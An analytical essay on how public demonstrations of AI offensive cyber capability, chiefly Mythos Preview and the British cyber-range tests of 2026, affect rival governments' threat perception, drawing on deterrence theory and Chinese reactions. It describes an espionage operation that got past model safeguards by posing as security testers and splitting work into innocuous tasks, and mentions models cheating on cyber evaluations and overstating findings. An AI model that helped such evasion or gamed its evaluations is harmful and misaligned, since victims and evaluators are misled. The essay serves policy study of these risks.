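# How public demonstrations of AI cyber capability affect adversary threat perception

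## What counts as a demonstration, and the terms needed to follow the argument

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. The announcement was a demonstration, meaning public evidence that an AI system can carry out offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic intended it as a warning to the software industry, but rival governments could read it too. The conclusions those governments draw about the other side's strength and plans can affect their defence spending, whom they spy on, and whether they threaten, attack or talk.

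Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical account the same day. The team had Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, attack known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test target lacked the sandbox that normally confines a compromised browser process. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a complete one the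 next morning.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had comparable models. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the company worried most about a model's skill at writing attacks, rather than its skill at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations. In October it began moving the members into a broader programme with three levels of access, which also covers newer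 models.

Carlini and colleagues kept most of the flaws secret because software makers had yet to repair over 99 per cent of them, and describing them would have helped attackers. They conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. In place of the details they published hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash or later produce a different file with the same hash, so once Anthropic releases the file, anyone can confirm that the company held it in April. Until then, nobody can tell from the hash what the file contains, and the researchers themselves point out that it could be empty. They promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

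### Zero-day, exploit and patch

In April, outsiders could check only a small set of flaws in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and the video library FFmpeg, all of which the software's makers had already repaired. The OpenBSD case is the easiest to follow, and it illustrates three terms. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw to gain control or cause damage. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

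OpenBSD has a reputation for security, and many firewalls run on it. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver acknowledges the bytes that have arrived. Since 1998 OpenBSD has supported acknowledgments that report separate ranges of bytes, so the sender can keep a list of the gaps and resend only those. The code checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start.

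That omission was harmless by itself, but Mythos Preview combined it with a second mistake. The internet's transmission protocol numbers bytes with 32-bit integers, which return to zero after reaching their maximum. OpenBSD compared two such numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which works only if they are within 2^31 (about two billion) of each other. An attacker could send a range starting about that far from any real value. The subtraction then gave the wrong sign, so the program treated the start as both below the gap and above the last acknowledged byte. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, wrote to an empty address and crashed.

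The flaw was 27 years old and, until its discovery, a zero-day. The exploit was a crafted message that could crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted connections, but it gave no control over the machine. OpenBSD (2026) published the patch on 25 March. It adds two lines and changes a third, so the program now discards a range that starts too early and checks that an entry exists before attaching anything to it. Anyone who reads the programming language C can compare those lines with Anthropic's account and see that they match. The later release of OpenBSD also contains the fix, according to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9*. The search's thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and also turned up several dozen lesser findings.

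A patch helps attackers as well as sceptics, because it shows where the flaw was. Machines remain open to attack until their owners install the patch. Security researchers use the term N-day for a flaw that has a patch but is still open on some machines.

The FreeBSD flaw was more serious because it let anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine running a common file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview both found the flaw and wrote the exploit with no help after the opening request. The flyingpenguin blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* pointed out that FreeBSD had patched the flaw on 26 March, that a security firm had exploited it again three days later using the older Opus 4.6, and that eight freely available models could all detect it. The post also argued that Mythos Preview had merely retrieved a 2007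 fix from its training data, but the public record does not settle whether it did. Carlini and colleagues had already acknowledged the Opus 4.6 exploit and said that it had needed human guidance. The remaining claim, that Mythos Preview wrote a difficult exploit unaided, is narrower than the headline claim but still substantial.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a wider review, drew a similar division between writing exploits and finding flaws. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's lead in finding flaws, because Project Glasswing had brought a surge of spending along with the new model, and older models given the same money might have found many of the same flaws.

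### Four kinds of demonstration

Demonstrations differ in who presents them and how much outsiders can check. A laboratory's announcement comes from the company that built the model, which knows the model best but also chooses the examples and has a commercial interest in the impression they make. Anthropic published a good deal about Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that this included a 244-page model card, the company's first for a model it was not selling. Anthropic also reported failures. For instance, several thousand scans of Linux produced no exploit that worked remotely, only ones that required an existing account on the machine. Still, for most of the flaws, the only evidence available to readers in April was the company's word and a hash.

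A government evaluator's test comes from a public body that did not build the model. One example is the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which appeared soon after the announcement. The institute set the model "capture the flag" tasks, which require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The institute then placed it inside a simulated company network and had it attempt a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. It took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

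The institute cautioned that its result applied only to small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker already had access, because its test network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A newer version of the model later completed that one too, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A foreign government cannot rerun these tests, because the network is private and the model is restricted, but it gets a second opinion, with stated limits, from a body that does not sell the model, though it does belong to a state.

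Threat reports describe what attackers have done with a model against real targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. A group that Anthropic called Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators posed as employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests, and split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent.

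Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it. In one sequence, the model ran for one to four hours and people worked for two to ten minutes. The model's output included stolen passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check it.

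Anthropic's account provides evidence from live operations, which a laboratory test cannot do, but outsiders can check very little of it. Anthropic named no victims, did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state, and published no technical traces for other investigators to compare with their own records. If the attribution is right, officials in Beijing could compare the account with what their own operators did, which few other readers can do. Anthropic has continued to publish reports on misuse, including one in September 2026.

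A model can reveal a capability by accident, when it does something on real systems that its operators did not intend. The owners of those systems may have records that can be used to check the developer's account.

### Threat, deterrence and stability

Threat perception is a government's estimate of what a rival can do to it and what the rival intends. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much each part matters. *Threat Perception in International Relations* (Miguel, 2013) contrasts an older school with the political scientist Stephen Walt. The older school held that threat grows with the gap in power between two states, while Walt counted four factors: total resources, distance, offensive capability and intentions that others see as aggressive.

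A foreign analyst could use the Mythos announcement to estimate both capability and intentions. The OpenBSD patch is evidence of capability. The evidence about intentions is in other passages, where Anthropic listed China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, disclosed that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials, and wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. These statements came from a company rather than a government, but the analyst may not make that distinction.

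Deterrence means discouraging an attack by changing what the attacker expects to follow from it. The encyclopedia entry *Deterrence theory* expresses the condition as an inequality. Deterrence holds when

(probability of retaliation × cost of retaliation) > (probability of success × benefit of success).

Suppose an attacker sees a 20 per cent chance of retaliation that would cost it 50, and a 50 per cent chance of a success worth 30. It attacks because the expected gain of 15 exceeds the expected cost of 10. In deterrence by punishment, the defender convinces the attacker that the chance of retaliation is really 40 per cent, which raises the expected cost to 20. In deterrence by denial, the defender repairs its software until the chance of success falls to 25 per cent, which cuts the expected gain to 7.5. All these figures are the attacker's own estimates, and in *Deterrence and Perception*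 the political scientist Robert Jervis warned that deterrence can misfire when the two sides hold different beliefs about the costs or about the likelihood that anyone will impose them.

A pre-emptive attack is a first strike made in the belief that the other side is about to attack. A preventive attack is made when no attack is near, because the attacker expects the rival to be stronger later. The Royal Australian Air Force distinguishes them in much the same way. It treats a pre-emptive strike as a response to an obvious and imminent danger, and a preventive strike as an attempt to stop an adversary from acquiring the means to attack.

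A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states fear each other more when they cannot tell offensive from defensive capabilities, and less when they can and defence has the advantage. AI models for cyber work are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Carlini and colleagues observed that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

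Strategic stability is a condition in which no side has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for advantage.

### What a rival can do

A government that learns of a rival's demonstration has six broad responses open to it, and it can combine several of them.

- It can dismiss the demonstration as marketing or bluff and change nothing.
- It can harden its own systems, by installing patches faster, replacing old software or cutting important networks off from the internet.
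- It can copy the capability through its own research, or steal the model or the methods behind it.
- It can hold back from an attack it would otherwise have made, because it now expects retaliation or failure. In that case the demonstration has deterred it.
- It can attack, whether by sabotage or by military force, to stop the rival from using the capability or from extending it.
- It can negotiate, seeking limits on what both sides build or do, or at least a channel for explaining incidents.

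## What a demonstration shows a rival and what it costs the side that gives it

A government choosing among these responses needs to estimate its rival's strength, and with most weapons the rival supplies some of the evidence by displaying them. *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) gives the example of an air show, where anyone who watches a MiG-29 fighter perform its Cobra manoeuvre can tell that the aircraft would be dangerous in a dogfight. The same is true of a missile shown on television or a publicised test of missile defences. The owner loses little by showing such weapons, because they work just as well afterwards.

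### Why a cyber weapon is hard to show

An exploit works only while the flaw it uses remains unpatched. Suppose a state threatens to open a particular dam's floodgates and proves that it can reach the controls. The operator will patch the software or disconnect the controls from the internet, and the state can no longer carry out its threat. Neuman and Poznansky explain why this makes coercion difficult. The rival has to judge how much damage an attack would do and whether the state making the threat has the resolve to carry it out. The damage from aircraft and missiles is usually clear, so the rival is unsure only of the state's resolve, but with cyber weapons it is unsure of both.

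The sender can keep the exploit secret and assert that it has one. That claim is cheap talk, because nobody can check it and a state with no exploit could make it just as easily. Even an honest sender may not know how much harm it is threatening. *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (Libicki 2009), a study for the American research organisation RAND, observed that the damage from a cyberattack is hard to predict and that such attacks "deplete themselves quickly".

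### When states reveal secret capabilities

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines the same problem in a larger class of weapons and methods, called clandestine capabilities, which depend on secrecy for their effect. An earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), uses the example of alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. North Korea could repair the weaknesses those methods exploited if it understood what they were, but the methods could not influence its decisions if it knew nothing about them.

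Most earlier scholars concluded that states have few reasons to reveal such capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* qualifies that conclusion for long peacetime competitions. In a crisis or a war, secrecy is very valuable because fighting may be close. Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that a state in a rivalry lasting decades is also trying to impress allies, voters and undecided governments. It may accept some loss of military advantage to do so.

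Whether a state reveals or hides a capability depends partly on the capability's uniqueness (whether the state has, or could develop, another way of doing the same thing) and the adversary's responsiveness (how quickly and how well it could develop a countermeasure). A state is more likely to reveal a capability when it could duplicate it or doubts that the adversary can respond. It has the strongest reason to hide a capability that it could not replace and that the adversary could easily counter.

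Green and Long's main historical case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Early in the Cold War those missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast. In the 1960s the United States was very good at following them, and its leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviet Union would respond by building quieter submarines. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Soviet Union did build them. The United States needed years to regain part of its ability to track them.

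By contrast, the Reagan administration chose disclosure in 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner. It released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Green and Long suggest that it could risk this because the interception method was useful but hardly unique, and because new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for a Soviet air defence force that disliked change.

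A state can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective and apparently fed Soviet intelligence false details of the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat the aircraft. Holmes recommends a version without deception, in which a navy reveals that it can hit ships from a certain distance but keeps the technical data secret. An AI evaluator does much the same when it publishes success rates but withholds the working attacks.

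### Brandishing an arsenal and burning an exploit

Libicki returned to the problem in *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities* (2013), a study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. It starts from the premise that deterrence requires others to have a good idea of what American reprisals could do, and that cyber capabilities are hard to display. According to ClearanceJobs (2013), he wanted brandishing to declare a capability, suggest that the state might use it in a particular circumstance, and indicate that it would really hurt. He warned that a target could misread the display and that its success would depend on the rest of the state's deterrent.

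According to the summary of the study in Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a state can weaken a rival's trust in its own data merely by suggesting that it has already corrupted that data. The rival's response depends on how it interprets the state's motive and timing.

Neuman and Poznansky went further and argued that a state could make use of the fact that exploits are perishable. They imagine a state with several exploits privately sending a rival's leaders a demand, along with the details of an unused zero-day in the rival's systems. The rival can now patch the flaw, so the sender has "burned" it.

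The rival can also be reasonably sure that the sender's remaining exploits are at least as damaging as the one it gave up. The gift is also a costly signal, an act that is believed because a sender who did not mean it would be unwilling to make the sacrifice. Serious cyber weapons have taken a lot of work. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, for example, required months of planning and reconnaissance. The sender can also choose which exploit to give up, and giving up a way to cut a region's power suggests that more is at stake than giving up a way to block a database.

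Burning an exploit, or deliberately revealing it, may disable more weapons than the sender intended, because several may rely on the same way into a system and stop working once it is patched. Neuman and Poznansky think this risk is smaller when each tool is made for one target. The rival may also fail to understand the message. The argument applies to only part of cyber conflict, since most attacks do not use zero-days.

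### What changes when a model can find more flaws

A model that finds flaws and writes exploits can produce more exploits after its owner reveals one. When Anthropic described the OpenBSD flaw in April, it gave up one example, a flaw that had already been patched, and kept the model. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that AI had found many more flaws, this time in the software inside internet-connected devices.

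The flaw and the model therefore differ on both of Green and Long's variables. A rival can counter a single published flaw in days by installing the patch, but the side that revealed it loses little because the flaw is replaceable. The model is expensive to replace, but a rival could counter it only by repairing its own software faster than the model finds new flaws, and knowing about one old flaw in OpenBSD hardly helps with that. The case for showing patched examples is thus stronger on both variables than the case for showing an exploit from a small stockpile.

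The difference is one of degree, because governments employed skilled people to find flaws long before they had AI models, and those people could also look for a new exploit after exposing one. A model is cheaper and faster than a human team, and outsiders can test it more easily. No intelligence agency would lend its best hackers to a foreign institute for testing, but an evaluator can run the same model a dozen times against the same network, count the successes and compare the results with those of last year's model.

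In Neuman and Poznansky's scheme, however, the rival takes the threat seriously partly because the sender has given up something valuable. If a laboratory can find another serious flaw as cheaply as Anthropic found the one in OpenBSD, giving one up is weak evidence of anyone's will to fight. The sender in their scheme is also a government making a demand, whereas Anthropic was a company asking software makers to repair their products. Anthropic's demonstration did the first of Libicki's three jobs and part of the third, by declaring a capability and giving some idea of the harm. It did not show when the United States would use such a model, so a rival needs other evidence of that.

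### Defenders, imitators and access

The claim that publication leaves the means intact needs qualification, because a model keeps its value as a weapon only while there are flaws worth finding, and defenders now use the same kind of model to remove them. According to a speech that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), prepared in early November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The rival government that the demonstration alarmed can install the Linux patches too, since they are available to anyone.

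It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks would probably increase. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), but none of them exploited a new kind of weakness. The attackers were using AI to work faster and more cheaply against organisations that had neglected basic security. A rival that judges the danger by the number of zero-days in an announcement may therefore misjudge it.

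A demonstration also shows rivals that the task is feasible. A government that doubted whether a model could write a difficult exploit unaided no longer has to spend money to find out, and it can assign its researchers to a goal that somebody has already reached. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange about Green and Long's article, includes a reply on a related danger, the spread of the technology itself.

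The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models. AISI found that by mid-2026 the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would also match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If they do, the leading side's capability will not be unique for long, so that side would have less to lose by revealing it and less time to benefit.

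Finally, an attacker still has to reach the particular system it wants to damage. Neuman and Poznansky cite Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said that a cyber operation often needs a tool made by hand for one target. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, required detailed intelligence about the Siemens controllers that ran them and about Iran's enrichment practices. An attacker whose model finds a flaw in Linux still has to learn which machine in a foreign ministry runs the flawed version and how to reach it. The model may shorten that work, but a general demonstration is weak evidence that the attacker can reach any one target.

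### The British test of December 2026

How much a model can do once it has reached a network is easier to test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated network for practice attacks, and this one imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the range that Mythos Preview completed in April, it has strong defences and no planted route for a model to find.

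AISI built the range over five months with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate sections for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for attacks. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no network password. Its goal was to recover the stored form of an administrator's password and so gain control of the Windows systems in the research section. It received no other guidance.

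*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

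The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off, so the result does not describe what an ordinary customer could do. Monitoring software was running, but nobody was there to respond to its alerts. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in a simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models send messages that appeared to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected services without breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the test gives little evidence about how they would have got past those machines. Most real companies also rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy did not include.

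AISI nevertheless called its result a floor on what the models can do, as Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. A larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled person steering the model might each improve it. Given the caveats, the result shows that these models can, for a few hundred dollars, take over a carefully secured but unattended Windows network if they start with a connection to it. A rival cannot infer from this that they would also defeat a network with an alert security team.

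Another outside test found a clearer limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

A foreign analyst can also treat what the British government did next as evidence. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told organisations that the progress of AI models "changes the risk calculus" for all of them. Following such advice will cost British organisations money, and a government that thought the result was hype would have little reason to ask them to spend it. The analyst might still discount the test somewhat, because Britain is an American ally and the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence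 agency.

### How far the evidence should move a rival's estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare a company's announcement with an outside test. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that would appear either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

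In an example with invented numbers, an analyst is assessing the claim that a rival country's best model can take over a well-secured network without human help. She begins with a probability of 0.20, so her odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. The company that built the model then announces that it can. She thinks the company would be 90 per cent likely to say so if it were true, and 50 per cent likely if it were false, because it wants customers and investors. The announcement therefore multiplies her odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8, which raises them to 0.45, a probability of about 0.31.

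Next, an outside evaluator reports that the model passed a difficult test. The analyst gives a capable model an 80 per cent chance of passing. She gives an incapable one 10 per cent, since the test may have been easier than its designers intended or the model may have cheated. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8, so the odds rise from 0.45 to 3.6 and the probability to about 0.78. The test accounts for most of the increase in her estimate. Without the announcement, it would have raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.67.

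With the same figures, if the company had said nothing, the ratio would have been 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2, and the analyst's estimate would have fallen to about 0.05. A capable side that stays silent may lead its rival to underestimate it, which is the political disadvantage of concealment that Green and Long describe. The analyst can infer nothing from silence if he or she knows that the other side's laboratories keep such results secret as a matter of policy, because silence is then equally likely whether or not they have the capability.

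Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if, among models that lack the ability, a false announcement does not make a false pass more likely. The analyst may doubt this, because OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it, and a company might offer only models that it expects to do well. If she therefore lowers the ratio for the test from 8 to 3, her final estimate is 0.57.

Her starting probability also matters. With the original ratios, a government that began at 0.05 would reach only 0.43 after the same announcement and test. One that began at 0.60, perhaps because its spies had already reported progress, would reach 0.96.

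## How rival governments read the demonstrations of 2026

Governments do not publish their starting probabilities. Outsiders have to use articles, interviews and leaks to infer what a rival concluded, and most of that material for 2026 comes from China. The sources range from the head of an intelligence ministry to anonymous bloggers, and few of them speak for the state.

### The first reactions in China

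Technology journalists and security workers reacted first. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April, described the mood in the Chinese technology press as close to "slightly-grudging esteem" and found few people loudly doubting what Anthropic said its model could do. This was a little surprising, because Anthropic does not offer its models in China and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is well known there for supporting controls on chip exports. Some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI" but still use it. A pseudonymous writer for GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended the decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public.

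Others suspected a sales pitch. Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic telling companies that evil nations were six months to a year from having the same capability, offering to protect those that shared its values, and then asking for payment. "Collecting protection money makes money too", it remarked. The influencer account Cyber Zen Heart thought that Anthropic had real safety concerns but also wanted power over prices. Neither disputed that the model worked. Companies would have reason to pay for protection only if the danger were real, and Founder Park worried mainly that Chinese laboratories would find it harder to catch up once American companies stopped selling their best models.

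A security researcher using the name Wen'an told the consumer outlet X.PIN that the published flaws would not empty anyone's payment account. Wen'an worried instead that serious attacks, which had taken skilled people months, might soon need hardly any skill. Wen'an also thought giving large companies the model first was sensible.

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC came closest to a strategic reading. They noted that Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices run much of the open-source software in which Mythos Preview had found flaws. Members of Project Glasswing could find and fix those flaws quickly, but Chinese suppliers were excluded and would have to find them on their own, leaving their systems exposed for longer. The analysts expected the gap between American and Chinese defences to widen, and foreign states' attacks on China to become harder to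 detect.

The argument made by IDC's analysts is strongest for software that only Chinese organisations use. Linux patches are public, so exclusion from Glasswing only delays a Chinese bank's repairs to Linux, but no Glasswing member is likely to repair a payment system written for that bank. An American agency that obtained a copy of the system could search it for flaws with Mythos, which the bank could not use. However, the analysts were not speaking for the Chinese government, and Chinese security suppliers would gain if the state paid to close the gap the analysts described.

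### From scepticism to concern

According to *From scepticism to concern*, an AI news digest from The Unvarnished AI Gazette, Hong Kong's South China Morning Post was reporting by late April that Chinese security experts were beginning to warn about attacks using models such as Mythos. The digest also said that China relies on surveillance and on networks cut off from the internet, which might not stop attacks devised by a model.

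The newspaper's headline implies that the experts had been sceptical earlier, but ChinaTalk found little open doubt in the first days. The two accounts may describe different people, since journalists who follow AI companies were more willing to believe Anthropic than were security professionals who had heard many vendors exaggerate. The evidence that Chinese opinion in general shifted from disbelief to alarm is therefore weak.

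*China is terrified of Anthropic's Mythos* (Clark, 2026), posted to a mailing list in May, contains a machine translation of an essay by someone who claimed many years in Chinese cybersecurity. The essayist compared China to an army still sharpening swords while its opponent brought out a Gatling gun. The title attributes this fear to "China", but the essay shows only that one practitioner was worried.

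Reports can also present company statements as government views. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at the conference where his company presented what TechRadar described as its own answer to Mythos. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* cited the remark as an example of what "Chinese officials" thought. Zhou had a commercial incentive to make Mythos sound frightening, since fear of it would increase demand for his company's product.

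### What officials said

Bloomberg published the first substantial account of official opinion in August, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to OODA Loop's summary, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, officials in Beijing worried that Mythos and other advanced American models could be used as offensive weapons. They also questioned why Anthropic would not let China use the models for normal purposes.

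The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reported that Chinese officials were preparing responses in case Washington acted first. They were considering sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to a list of restricted entities. Anthropic does no business in China, so a penalty would barely hurt it. The Next Web interpreted the plan as a signal.

Chen Yixin heads China's Ministry of State Security, which runs foreign intelligence and the secret police. In September, he published a warning about AI cyber threats in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen identified Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could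 now quickly find large numbers of flaws, link them into a route of attack, and carry out complex intrusions, which he said posed serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure.

Chen's warning concerned what the two models could do, and it matches what the companies had published. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and he did not mention China's own offensive operations, which Beijing routinely denies. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a threat report about a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search for flaws and had found several zero-days in a major security product. According to Anthropic, two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

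Cyberattack was only one of six AI risks on Chen's list. The first was political. He feared that "hostile forces" would use AI to produce rumours and harmful information cheaply and in bulk. He also complained about foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good". Mythos supported both that complaint and the security warning, because it is a powerful American model that China cannot obtain.

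OpenAI had presented the second model on Chen's list as a tool for defence. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview for defenders, much as Anthropic had done with Project Glasswing. Restricting a model to defenders keeps it from criminals but does not reassure a government outside the group. Chen read both releases as increases in someone else's power to attack, as Jervis's account of the security dilemma would predict for a technology that serves both attack and defence.

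### From capability to intent

A rival's capability is dangerous only if the rival might use it. China presumably does not worry much about a Russian model that could break into Chinese banks if it is sure that Russia would never try. An analyst can separate the two judgments by writing

probability of a threat = probability that the rival has the capability × probability that it would use it against us, if it had it.

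The outside tests of Mythos Preview and its successors provide evidence about capability but almost none about intent, because a model's success rate on a simulated network is the same whoever owns it.

Many Chinese writers had formed a view of American intent long before 2026. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which examined 140 Chinese articles, quotes Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence company. Wang wrote that military powers led by the United States had planned their AI research to widen the gap with potential opponents, and that China urgently needed to catch up. Wang's employer stood to win contracts if Beijing agreed. Even so, an official who had read such articles for years would not need anything from Anthropic to see a motive for American hacking.

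### Whether a private laboratory counts as the state

Companies produced the demonstrations, and Anthropic was in open conflict with part of the US government when it announced Mythos Preview. A foreign official might therefore have concluded that the model revealed little about American state power.

The best evidence on this question concerns AlphaGo, a program made by the London laboratory DeepMind. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. A year later it played the world champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, and its play "shocked" him, according to Lawfare. AlphaGo had no military use. DeepMind's owner, Google's parent company, was American.

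Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), a doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to study how the Chinese military responded to AlphaGo. The military's interest in AI would probably have risen anyway, so simply comparing the years before and after AlphaGo would overstate the program's effect. Such a trend can be strong. A study in War on the Rocks found that articles mentioning AI, "intelligentization" or unmanned systems in the People's Liberation Army's daily newspaper rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025.

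Xiao used the synthetic control method to deal with this. The researcher finds other series that the event did not affect and combines them in a weighted average that closely follows the affected series before the event. The average then serves as an estimate of what would have happened without it:

estimated effect = observed value − weighted average of the comparison series.

In an invented example, military articles on AI and the weighted average both stand at 40 a month before the AlphaGo match. If the articles then rise to 80 and the average to 50, the estimated effect is 30 articles a month, and the other 10 belong to the general trend. Xiao found a significant increase in military AI publications after AlphaGo and called it a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

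Xiao also read the texts, which are more direct evidence. In them, Chinese military researchers regularly connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power and treated private companies' capabilities as an extension of the state's. They drew this conclusion even though DeepMind is based in London and had demonstrated its system on a board game. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, and its announcement of Mythos linked the model to American national security. If the same researchers applied the same reasoning to Mythos, they would have had much more evidence for that conclusion.

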